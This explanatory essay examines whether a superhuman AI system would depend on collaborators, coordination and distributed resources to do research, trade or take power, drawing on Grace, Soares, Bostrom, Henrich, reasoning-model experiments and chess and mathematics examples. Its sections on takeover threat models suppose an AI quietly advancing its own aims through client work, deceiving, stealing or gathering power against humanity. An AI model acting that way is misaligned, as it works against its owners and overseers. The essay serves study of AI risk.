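# Whether a superhuman AI system is limited by its need for collaborators, coordination and distributed resources

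## What the question is and the terms it needs

A superhuman AI system is one somewhat more capable than the most capable human at the work in question. Writers on AI safety and the economics of technology disagree about whether such a system could achieve great things alone or would depend on collaborators, coordination and resources that others hold. People inherit knowledge from one another, split up work, borrow tools and money, and act with other people's permission. An AI system might reason better than any person and still lack some of these advantages. The dispute is about how much this would limit it in research, in commerce and in an attempt to take power from humanity, the case that most concerns writers on AI risk.

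The inference at issue is that a system smarter than any human could therefore overpower humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) places it within a longer argument for existential risk ("x-risk"). In that argument, superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, their goals will probably be bad for people, and they will be able to take control, either quickly or by gathering power and resources over time. The question of collaborators concerns the last step. In Grace's reading, anyone who takes that step treats an individual human's mental capacity as the level a machine must pass to match humanity's capacity for gaining power.

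No single person runs a power grid, fields an army, or designs a vaccine and gets it to a billion people. Showing that a machine can outthink any one person does not by itself show that it can outperform many people working together with equipment, institutions and a stock of knowledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The systems they have in mind may become "smarter than humanity collectively", a phrase quoted in a Lawfare article. The objection that surpassing any individual is not the same as surpassing a society has little force against such a system. It is still unclear whether a machine that has only surpassed the best individual can reach that level, and what it would need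 to get there.

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether a system must outperform individual people or large groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and perform much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a much higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*, reserving "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they suggest that the system should beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated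 experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would otherwise keep raising the standard the system has to meet.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining a system as superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decline to use this definition, partly because it may be a far harder test to pass, and partly because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

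### What a lone system might lack

The word "collaboration" often covers three needs: other minds to work with, a way to coordinate them, and resources that others hold. Someone who wants to build a bridge needs engineers. To coordinate them, she needs a plan for what each of them does and when, and a way to get the surveyor's findings to the designer. She also needs steel, land, a bank loan and a permit. She can have any two of these three things and still lack the other.

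A group of minds achieves little without coordination. *Superminds Test* (2026) reports that a large society of AI agents failed to outperform single leading models on hard reasoning, chiefly because the agents barely responded to one another. Coordination cost is the time, computation and errors that come from dividing work, passing messages and combining results. It rises partly because the number of pairs in a group grows much faster than the number of members, as the encyclopedia entry *Group Size* points out. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which is why large organisations do not let everyone talk to everyone.

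Distributed resources are the knowledge, equipment, money, computing power and authority that many separate people and organisations hold. Some of the knowledge is tacit, meaning know-how that people acquire by practice and never write down. Another kind of resource is affordances, the things an agent's position lets it do, such as own property, sign contracts, run code or be listened to. Grace argues that a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, pay them or elect them president, and people can decide how many of these affordances to extend to a machine. More intelligence might help an AI system gain affordances, but it does not include them.

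### One instance, many copies, mixed groups

"An AI system" can mean an instance or a collective. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task, memory and budget. A collective is several instances, or people and instances, that exchange information and divide work. Engineers make a related distinction between a single-agent system, in which one model works from one continuous record of its task, and a multi-agent system, in which several models pass messages to each other.

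Adding human minds is slow and expensive because it takes some twenty years to raise and educate another engineer. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom noted that artificial minds are easy to copy, and that each copy can begin with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. Genewein and colleagues go further and allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel. If the instances are alike, they could even pool the numerical adjustments by which a neural network learns. Whether a million coordinated copies are one system or a million is therefore partly a matter of definition, and it is hard to assess a claim that "one AI" could or could not do something without knowing how many instances are running.

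The combined capability of the AI systems matters a good deal. Grace suggests that systems which together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, whereas systems that together match a million present-day civilisations probably could. Nearly all the disagreement is about systems between those two levels.

Groups that mix humans and AIs are a separate case, and currently a common one. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call them "centaurs": one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, or many of both in changing arrangements. They also doubt that "human scale" is a clear measure, because human intelligence is already a collective property. This doubt has some merit, since a test of a single engineer's ability also measures her schooling, her notation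 and several centuries of other people's mathematics. A language model's knowledge likewise comes from text that very many people wrote. But one mind still differs from an organisation, because a single engineer cannot attend two meetings at once, however much she has learned from others.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three ways an intellect could surpass the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and does best on work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

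Speed and numbers are different advantages, even when they supply the same total labour. The guide's example is looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one of them would. The parallelisation penalty is the shortfall when many workers at once achieve less than one faster worker supplying the same total labour. A group's variety of knowledge and approaches can help offset this penalty, although a single fast mind could also try different approaches in turn. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. A quality superintelligence might, for instance, design and run a collective, but it would first need the computers to run it on.

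### How the answer depends on the task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner asked a similar question about people. *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (Steiner, 1966) distinguished what a group can accomplish from what it actually accomplishes. *Group size* (Jorgensen, 1973), a dissertation with Steiner on its committee, states the model as actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses, which come from poor coordination or flagging motivation. Three of Steiner's task types show how much potential productivity depends on the way a task combines the members' efforts.

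On an additive task, the group's result is the sum of its members' work. Pulling a rope is the standard example, though *The Ringelmann effect*, a 1974 study, found that the average pull per person fell as the first few co-workers joined. On a disjunctive task, the result is the work of the best member. A pub-quiz team needs only one person who knows the capital of Mongolia, although the University of Oregon's *Task performance* notes for students add that the team must recognise who that person is. On a conjunctive task, the weakest member limits everyone, as when climbers on one rope move at the pace of the slowest.

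A machine five times as good as any person would still be out-pulled at the rope by six people, if they lost nothing to poor timing. At the quiz it would need no team-mates. Roped to the climbers, it would not change their pace, and it could go faster only without them. In industry, a step that limits the whole process in this way, because the other steps cannot substitute for it, is called a bottleneck. The National Academies' *Organizational Linkages* (1994) gives the example of a car plant, where a more productive body shop may add nothing to the plant's output unless the later operations also speed up.

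Real projects mix these types. A research programme may be disjunctive when it looks for an idea, additive when it collects data, and conjunctive when it needs a result, a laboratory and a regulator's approval at the same time. Broad labels are also only a rough guide to how well groups will do. In the experiments reported in *The Task Space*, the advantage of groups varied almost as much within the categories of another well-known typology as it did overall.

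The case for a single outstanding mind is strongest on disjunctive tasks, as Grace concedes in a footnote to her own argument. Suppose mathematical problems are graded by difficulty, and several people can solve problems of level 9 but nobody can solve one of level 10. Human society cannot solve a level 10 problem either, since adding people does not help when none of them has what the problem requires. The first AI that solves one is only mildly better than the best person but, on this measure, better than all of society.

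The footnote describes an extreme case, in which every person's chance of success is zero. If each person has a small chance instead, a larger group is more likely to succeed. If a proportion *q* of people cannot solve a given problem, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least one who can is 1 − *q*ⁿ, a formula that Jorgensen credits to work of the 1950s.

Suppose 300 experts each solve 1% of a class of hard problems. If their successes are independent, meaning one expert's failure on a problem doesn't change the next expert's chance of solving it, the chance that all 300 fail on a given problem is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the group solves about 95% of the class. If they all had the same training and all fail on the same problems, the group solves only 1%. A single mind that solves 60% of the problems would do worse than the first group and much better than the second.

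Most real groups fall somewhere between thinking identically and thinking independently. Suppose the 300 experts belong to 30 schools of ten, and each school thinks independently of the others but its own members think exactly alike. They then solve about 26%, and the single mind again does better. If all the experts think independently, at least 92 are needed to outperform the single mind. Whether one great mind can beat a community therefore depends partly on how differently the community's members think, as well as on how many there are.

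The same calculation applies to copies of an AI. Five copies of the mind that solves 60% of the problems would together solve about 99% if they failed independently, but still only 60% if they all failed on the same problems. All these figures are for potential, in Steiner's sense. They depend on the group recognizing the right answer when a member has it, which is reasonable to expect for a proof that a computer can check but much less so for a diagnosis or a political strategy.

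Adding more experts also brings diminishing returns in this example. The first hundred independent experts cover 63% of the problems, the second hundred add 23 percentage points and the third hundred add fewer than nine. An advantage saturates when further gains in ability, or here in numbers, bring ever smaller gains in results. An advantage compounds when using it makes it larger, as when an AI system speeds up AI research and so helps to produce a more capable system. Much of the disagreement about superhuman AI is about whether its advantages will saturate or compound, and for which tasks.

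### Four views

Writers have given roughly four answers. The first is that power comes more from societies than from single minds, so what an AI system can do depends mainly on its connection to a society. The second is that a sufficiently capable mind needs no partners because it could do their work itself. The third is that an AI system does need partners but can supply them by copying itself. The fourth is that people control the knowledge and permission it needs, however many copies it runs.

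## The view that power comes from societies, not from single minds

Grace argues that people are powerful mostly because they share their small discoveries and have accumulated them over many generations. In her view, what one person can do therefore depends far more on the society around them than on their own brain. She disagrees with the claim, often made at the start of introductions to AI risk, that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. Those introductions infer from this claim that something even more intelligent would dominate humans.

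### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Grace's main illustration compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his, rather than from his own. Bob can also coordinate better with other people, through banks, instant messages and the internet, whereas Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes.

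An AI system with a human mind and no connection to a society would be in Alice's position. Grace says that human-level intelligence by itself achieves "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

The comparison shows that the era a person lives in matters more than how clever they are. It doesn't show how much cleverness matters within one era, which is closer to the situation of an AI system built today. Grace argues that present-day geniuses live much as other people do. Bob's work buys him a small share of the technology his society has produced, and adds almost nothing to it. Someone twice as intelligent as anyone else might buy a larger share, but of the same phones and medicines. To have technology twice as good, she would need to contribute as much as the whole society has, and even twice Bob's contribution would be almost nothing.

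The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. Grace argues that because groups of that size sometimes make fantastic new weapons, it doesn't follow that an entity somewhat smarter than one person would make better ones. She says that expectation is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She allows that a few individuals may have saved the project a great deal of labour, but suspects they were mostly the people running it.

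Headcount is a crude measure here, because most of those hundred thousand people built and operated the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and a better physicist could not have replaced their labor. The example is good evidence that one mind does not replace factories and the people in them, but weaker evidence about the scientific work, which involved far fewer people and where one person's idea could save everyone else months of effort. Grace accepts part of this, since she thinks a single mind can get furthest ahead in fields where few people work and the best of them account for most of the progress. She also limits her conclusion to a small number of systems somewhat above the best human.

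### What an AI system would still need

An AI system could probably get one of Bob's advantages, much of humanity's knowledge, by reading the internet. But people also learn by copying habits and customs, and from objects that other people designed. The owner of a factory benefits from the thinking of the engineers who built it, even if she couldn't explain all of it and it isn't all written down online. Grace still guesses that AI systems easily do better than humans at both absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. If so, she admits, her correction may make little difference to the conclusion of the argument for AI risk.

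This concedes a lot, because shared knowledge and coordination put Bob far ahead of Alice, and a machine with more of both would be better placed than Bob. The guess about coordination is less secure, since the agents in *Superminds Test* responded so little to one another. The guess about knowledge is easier to accept for anything people have written down.

If the concession is right, the main thing an AI system could still lack is affordances, since people may choose to grant it few. For example, a system without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics however well it reasoned.

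If most power comes from buying access to what a society produces, Grace expects AI systems to contribute to the common stock of technology, as people do. A household gains more by selling its labour than by trying to develop private technology. But when an AI system sells its labour, its owner probably gets the money. If so, a system that did the work of a hundred engineers for a year would end the year no richer. Grace suggests that a system could still use its work to advance its own aims slightly, for example by choosing wording for an advertisement that serves those aims and also satisfies the client.

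The argument about wages assumes that owners keep control of the money and of what the system does. It does not cover a system that steals or deceives, and Grace does not offer it as a guarantee. She concludes that somewhat superhuman systems would not destroy the world immediately or gather power as easily as one might imagine, but she allows that they might take power in the long run. In a reply to her, Nate Soares argues that one sufficiently capable mind needs no partners.

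### How much intelligence is worth

Many arguments for AI risk assume that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs any disadvantage in money, allies, social standing or trust. Grace knows of no reason to believe this. She distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more overall control now will tend to gain a still larger share. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain a larger share even if a rival starts with more of everything else. The first could be true even if the second is false, and the argument that an AI system with no property or allies would gain control depends on the second.

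Grace's evidence is cases where the cleverer party did not take over. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat more intelligent than the public. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. Grace also observes that many people who become rich or famous through mental ability, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying it, and that engineers and scientists, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become rich or famous less often.

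The income figure is the most concrete item on the list, but it is limited evidence. Test-makers set the IQ scale so that about one person in 44 scores 130 or more. People with ability that common face plenty of competition, which holds down their pay. Their salaries therefore don't show what a mind with no equal could earn or seize. The upper estimate is also three times the lower one. The figure does count against the idea that each small increase in intelligence brings a large increase in power, at least in the range where most people fall.

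A small difference in averages can also hide a large difference at the top. Suppose that elected officials average half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, above the public, with the same spread, which fits Grace's description of a slightly shifted curve. About 6.7% of officials would then score above 130, against 2.3% of the public, so such scores would be almost three times as common among officials. Even so, more than nine in ten officials would score below 130, which supports Grace's view that other things matter more in winning elections.

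The comparison with other species is the weakest part of the evidence. Elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything. Humans and chimpanzees are a more relevant pair, and humans decide whether chimpanzees survive. Grace would attribute this to culture, and she suggests in her essay that the small differences between human and ape brains may include ones that help with communication. But a chimpanzee raised by people does not learn to do skilled human work. Human minds had to differ from ape minds in some way before culture could accumulate, so the history of the species does not separate the effects of intelligence from those of society as clearly as the story of Alice and Bob does.

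Another objection is that humans are all so similar in ability that comparing them cannot show the effect of a very large difference, just as studying basketball players within a centimetre of each other in height cannot show how much height helps. Grace offers chess as a counterexample. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at somewhere between 400 and 2,800. Programs took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

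The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the difference in rating. For a difference of 2,000 points, that is about one point in every 100,000 games. This makes human differences in chess enormous, but it also shows that the better thinker almost always wins when thinking alone decides a contest. Grace's argument depends on people differing widely in the abilities that help them gain power, such as persuading, planning and organising, and chess ratings don't measure those. She also says that her estimate for random play comes from guesses on an internet forum.

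How much a mind could gain by surpassing humans depends on what Grace calls headroom, the room for improvement above the best human performance. There is none in noughts and crosses and little in the design of forks. Chaotic systems such as the weather may be unpredictable to any mind. She expects much more headroom in competitive tasks and in tasks whose speed depends on thinking time, and guesses that there is a lot overall. Her evidence about people is not relevant to the amount of headroom, because it all comes from within the human range.

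Corporations are another test, since they can do far more than any individual and their goals differ from the public's. Grace points out that the standard argument for AI risk would imply that corporations will destroy humanity if "corporation" replaced "AI" in it. They cause harm, but people mostly keep them under control. She accepts that this may be because, for instance, corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. An employee can refuse an order or call a journalist. A collective of only AI instances might lack that check, so the record of corporations is only partly reassuring.

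### The collective brain

Grace names *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, as the standard reference for her claim about human success, though she says she has not read it. Henrich and others describe a society as a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* takes this idea furthest, arguing that an innovation no more needs a particular innovator than a thought needs a particular neuron. People's partial understanding of how the things around them work is enough for small improvements, but large leaps usually come from luck and from combining existing ideas.

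According to *Animal and human innovation*, Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich go further. They hold that social life and social learning have driven human inventiveness and even IQ, and they reject the view that innovations need unusually inventive individuals or an understanding of causes. *Eureka!* is more cautious and says only that technological innovations often result from collective, incremental effort. Someone has to invent a thing before others can copy it, however, and *Not by transmission alone* complains that most research in the field has concentrated on how ideas spread and which ones survive.

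Tasmania is the best-known case of a collective brain that may have shrunk. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older deposits but not in those from the last few thousand years, and fish bones become scarce around the time the bone tools disappear.

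Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that isolation explains the loss. In his model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person from the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners, by luck or talent, do better. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be more skilled. The average change in skill per generation is −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill holds steady when *N* equals e^(α/β − 0.577). That takes about 1,670 people if α is eight times β, and about 4,550 for a slightly harder skill where α is nine times β. A population cut off from its neighbours would therefore lose its hardest skills first and keep the easy ones.

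Other researchers dispute both the model and the history. Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argued that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment and way of life than on the size of their population, and that the Tasmanians' tools met their needs. Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), challenged the assumption that learners copy the best person and found that the wider evidence for an effect of population size was weak. Giving up fish may have made sense if seals and other fatty foods were easier to get. The model shows how a small group could lose skills, but evidence from one island with a sparse archaeological record can't establish that this is what happened.

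Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, an AI system would be in a different position, because the loss in his model comes from imperfect copying and a computer can copy a trained AI model exactly. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes innovation in a society to how much its members interact, how faithfully they pass things on, and how much they differ. Copies of one AI model could exchange messages quickly and would pass things on almost perfectly, but they might differ very little.

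The anthropology also gives some support to the lone mind. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which models how brains, groups and social learning grow together, notes that accumulated culture can make individuals better at learning alone. A person who has inherited algebra can discover things on her own that someone without it could not. Similarly, a model trained on a large part of human writing might need other minds less afterwards, even though it could not have existed without them.

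### Intelligence as something social

Grace treats intelligence as a property of individuals and argues that it matters less than people suppose. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that intelligence is itself social. In the March 2026 essay that introduced their "centaurs" and also appeared in *Science*, they call the idea of a single gigantic mind improving itself to godlike intelligence almost certainly wrong.

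They support this with a history of earlier "intelligence explosions", each of which, they argue, created a larger social unit of thought without changing individual brains. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language then let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations without having to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and they describe the system as "functionally more intelligent than he was".

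On this view, a language model is the latest step in the same history, because it learns from what people have said to each other. Evans and colleagues expect the next step to be a mixed society of billions of people and even more AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem would start a group of other agents and dissolve it when the problem is solved. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, with roles like those of judge and attorney in a court. They also warn against policies aimed at preventing a single dominant mind, which they think may never exist.

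The history is suggestive, but it can't settle what a machine could do. Humans had to form societies to think on a larger scale because nobody could enlarge a brain or connect two directly, but engineers can give an AI system more memory, computing power and time. Evans and colleagues therefore need evidence from AI systems, and they cite an experiment that two of them ran with other researchers.

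### Debate inside one model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models without this training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the chains of thought and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering a question, shifting to another point of view, setting two views against each other, and reconciling them.

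The reasoning models did much more of this. With the problem and the length of the text held constant, DeepSeek-R1's text was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain repeated questions and answers, and 21.3 points more likely to contain repeated shifts in perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to estimate the number of distinct perspectives in each text. A LessWrong commentary, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, estimates the averages from a chart at about 2.9 for the reasoning models and 1.4 for the others. To test Gemini's accuracy, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its counts had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers.

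All this shows that models which reason better also write more like people in conversation. To find out whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Its internal activity can be broken down into 32,768 recurring patterns, or features, and they picked one that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles of the kind that asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.)

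| Setting of the "surprise" feature | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the feature that makes the model more easily surprised doubled its accuracy, a gain of 28 points, and added about one clash of perspectives per text. Weakening the feature removed slightly more than one clash per text but lowered accuracy by only three points, so the amount of disagreement can't by itself explain both changes. The number of times the model checked its result fits better, since it rose by 5.8 when the feature was strengthened and fell by 2.3 when it was weakened. But in the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted, checking and similar habits account for less than a quarter of the gain.

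The researchers had also selected this feature from many. When they strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy was only about four points higher than when they strengthened randomly chosen features of other kinds. That difference is a better guide to what conversation in general contributes.

Their training experiments are harder to dismiss. They rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, almost entirely for correct answers to the puzzles and not at all for conversation. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it questioned and contradicted itself more often. They then trained some models on worked examples before the reward training. The examples were written either as a dialogue between several characters or as a monologue, with the same problems and correct answers. After 40 rounds of reward training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues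 solved about 38% of the puzzles, and the one trained on monologues solved 28%. For a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 rounds were 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues.

Dialogue helped these models learn, but its effect on their final accuracy depended on the model. The two Qwen versions finished at almost the same accuracy, according to the LessWrong commentary. It also attributes about 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in the main comparison to conversational and social behaviours. Evans and colleagues go further than the experiment supports when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" that advantage.

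It is also uncertain whether anything inside the models corresponds to separate characters. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for eight problem-solving roles, such as planner and verifier, in the internal activity of four models. Activity linked to these roles predicted whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than randomly chosen directions of activity did. Strengthening or weakening particular roles at particular stages raised accuracy by one to four points in three models and lowered it from 53% to 38.5% in the fourth. The study used a different test and different problems from Kim and colleagues, so it doesn't refute their work, but it gives little support to the idea that a model contains several characters. A model may simply have learned from human writing that phrases like "wait, that can't be right"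 tend to come before a correction.

Import AI (2026) noted with some surprise that none of the six models was Google's, although several of the researchers work there. The effect might be stronger or weaker in other companies' larger systems.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the texts record a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. In either case, one model produced all the voices without consulting a second instance. If good reasoning needs objections and second opinions, a single model can apparently supply at least some of them itself. *Mixture of Debaters* (2026) describes an attempt to use this ability by moving debate inside one model, to save the memory, communication and delay that several separate models would require.

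The experiment therefore gives some support to Evans and colleagues' idea that reasoning improves when it takes the form of an argument between different views. But it counts against their idea that more powerful AI must come from many separate minds, since a single model benefited from this kind of argument.

Evans and colleagues can fairly reply that the model learned to argue from a society's writing. That explains where the ability came from, but an engineer who learned everything she knows from other people can still work productively alone for a week. An internal debate is still a poor substitute for a society in other ways. All the voices draw on the same training, so a fact missing from one is missing from the rest, and they may share the same mistakes. They also can't supply Bob's bank or his factories.

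## The view that one sufficiently capable mind needs no partners

Nate Soares replied briefly to Grace's essay on Twitter, and a reader copied his reply into the essay's comments. Grace had argued that the usual argument for AI risk would also predict that corporations will destroy humanity. Soares replied that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that if they could, people would need to give those corporations good values. Grace also doubted that intelligence outweighs other advantages. Soares responded with the example of the ribosome, the part of a living cell that assembles proteins. He wrote that ribosomes show that some great powers are "cognition-bound", meaning that people lack them only because they can't think well enough.

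Both replies assume that more thinkers cannot make up for worse thinking. If so, an AI system far above the human level would not need colleagues, because it could do their thinking better than they could. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view most firmly. Bostrom holds only part of it, because he allows for collective as well as quality superintelligence. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, he reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any human group so far.

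### Why more people do not make a better thinker

Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing about AI, has a fuller version of the point about corporations in its article *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. The article considers how a company the size of Microsoft would have played Go in 2010, when the best players were still human. The company could find its strongest player, but his colleagues could do little to improve his moves, so the world champion would still win. By contrast, Boeing's engineers can work on an airliner's wings, controls and cabin at the same time, and together they design a far better aircraft than any one of them could.

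Arbital argues that large-scale strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, because companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their own chief executive. This is an impression of companies rather than a measurement, and the case for a single mind depends heavily on it. One exceptional mind might be enough if taking power from humanity mainly requires finding a strategy that nobody else can see. But if it is more like producing an airliner, which requires getting thousands of separate jobs right, a mind somewhat better than the best engineer would still do worse than a company like Boeing.

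Size also gives companies no basic advantage in speed because, according to Arbital, "speed does not parallelize". Some thinking has to happen in order because each step uses the result of the previous one. A mind a thousand times faster than a person's could finish a year of such thinking in about nine hours, while a thousand people would still need a year. A machine might also hold a whole problem in one enlarged mind, whereas people have to explain their ideas to each other in words.

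A commenter on the AISafety.info article disagrees, and sees no reason why a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could not emulate a greater one. In principle this is right, because people with pencils can carry out any calculation that a computer can. But it could be very slow. If a billion people each did one multiplication every ten seconds, without mistakes, and shared the results instantly, they would do 100 million multiplications a second. If a language model needs 100 billion for each word, they would produce one word about every 17 minutes. This rules out only the crudest kind of organisation, in which people do arithmetic and never use their own judgement. A chess game played in 1999 shows what a crowd can do when its members think for themselves.

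### Kasparov versus the World

Arbital cites a chess game between Garry Kasparov and the World Team as a case where a large group did not beat the best individual. Kasparov, the leading player of the time, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from more than 75 countries. He had 12 hours for each move. Four players aged 14 to 19 then had 12 hours to recommend replies, and the World Team had 18 hours to discuss them and vote, with the most popular move being played. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

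Choosing a chess move is close to a disjunctive task, in which a group can do no better than its best member. If nobody on the World Team saw as much as Kasparov, adding more players of the same ability would not have helped.

However, a game is a long series of these choices, and one bad vote can undo dozens of good ones. A team that chose a sound move 98% of the time would play 62 moves without a mistake in only 29% of games. At 99.5%, it would do so in 73%. A crowd could therefore lose to a steadier opponent even if somebody in it had seen the right reply on every move. The World's defeat may reflect the voting as much as its members' ability to think.

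The World also came much closer to winning than the result suggests. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. On its tenth move, the World played a queen move that did not appear in any recorded game. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four official analysts, had found the move, and it won 53% of the vote. Four moves later, many commentators thought the World was at least equal and that Kasparov might be in difficulty.

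Krush became the team's informal coordinator. She kept a tree of possible continuations and updated it with suggestions and refutations from the public bulletin board. This saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters an argument for each move she recommended. Stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began to send her their ideas. On move 18, the other three analysts all recommended the same knight move, but Krush backed a subtle pawn move that Khalifman had found, and it won the vote by 43% to 35%. Voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

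Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. The organisers of the 1999 game added the analysts, the bulletin board and the slow pace because they feared another rout. Two games against different opponents can't isolate the effect of coordination, but they suggest that it can make a crowd play much better.

It is harder to say whether the World played better than its own best member would have. It had help from grandmasters and chess programs, and days to check each move. Kasparov also sometimes consulted two other players. The game doesn't refute Soares's claim, because he is writing about minds far above the human level, and Kasparov was only somewhat better than the grandmasters who opposed him. The same crowd, without programs of its own, would almost certainly lose to a present-day chess program, however well Krush organised it.

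### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Research mathematics allows a more current comparison between one AI system and everyone who has worked on a problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check every step.

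Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups, which brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
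|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The score of two depends on a correction to the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they metered Astra's spending at an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. At the true prices, its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. They then counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a disproof of problem 1 that Astra found in the same run for $405.

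Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The largest number in that set, 8, is half of 2⁴. For larger sets, mathematicians had reduced the largest number from half of 2ⁿ to about 0.22 of it. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not fall below some fixed level above zero, but Astra proved that it can get as close to zero as one likes.

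Problem 548, which dates from 1962, is whether a network with enough links must contain every tree, or branching pattern, of a given size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof of the full statement surprisingly short and elegant.

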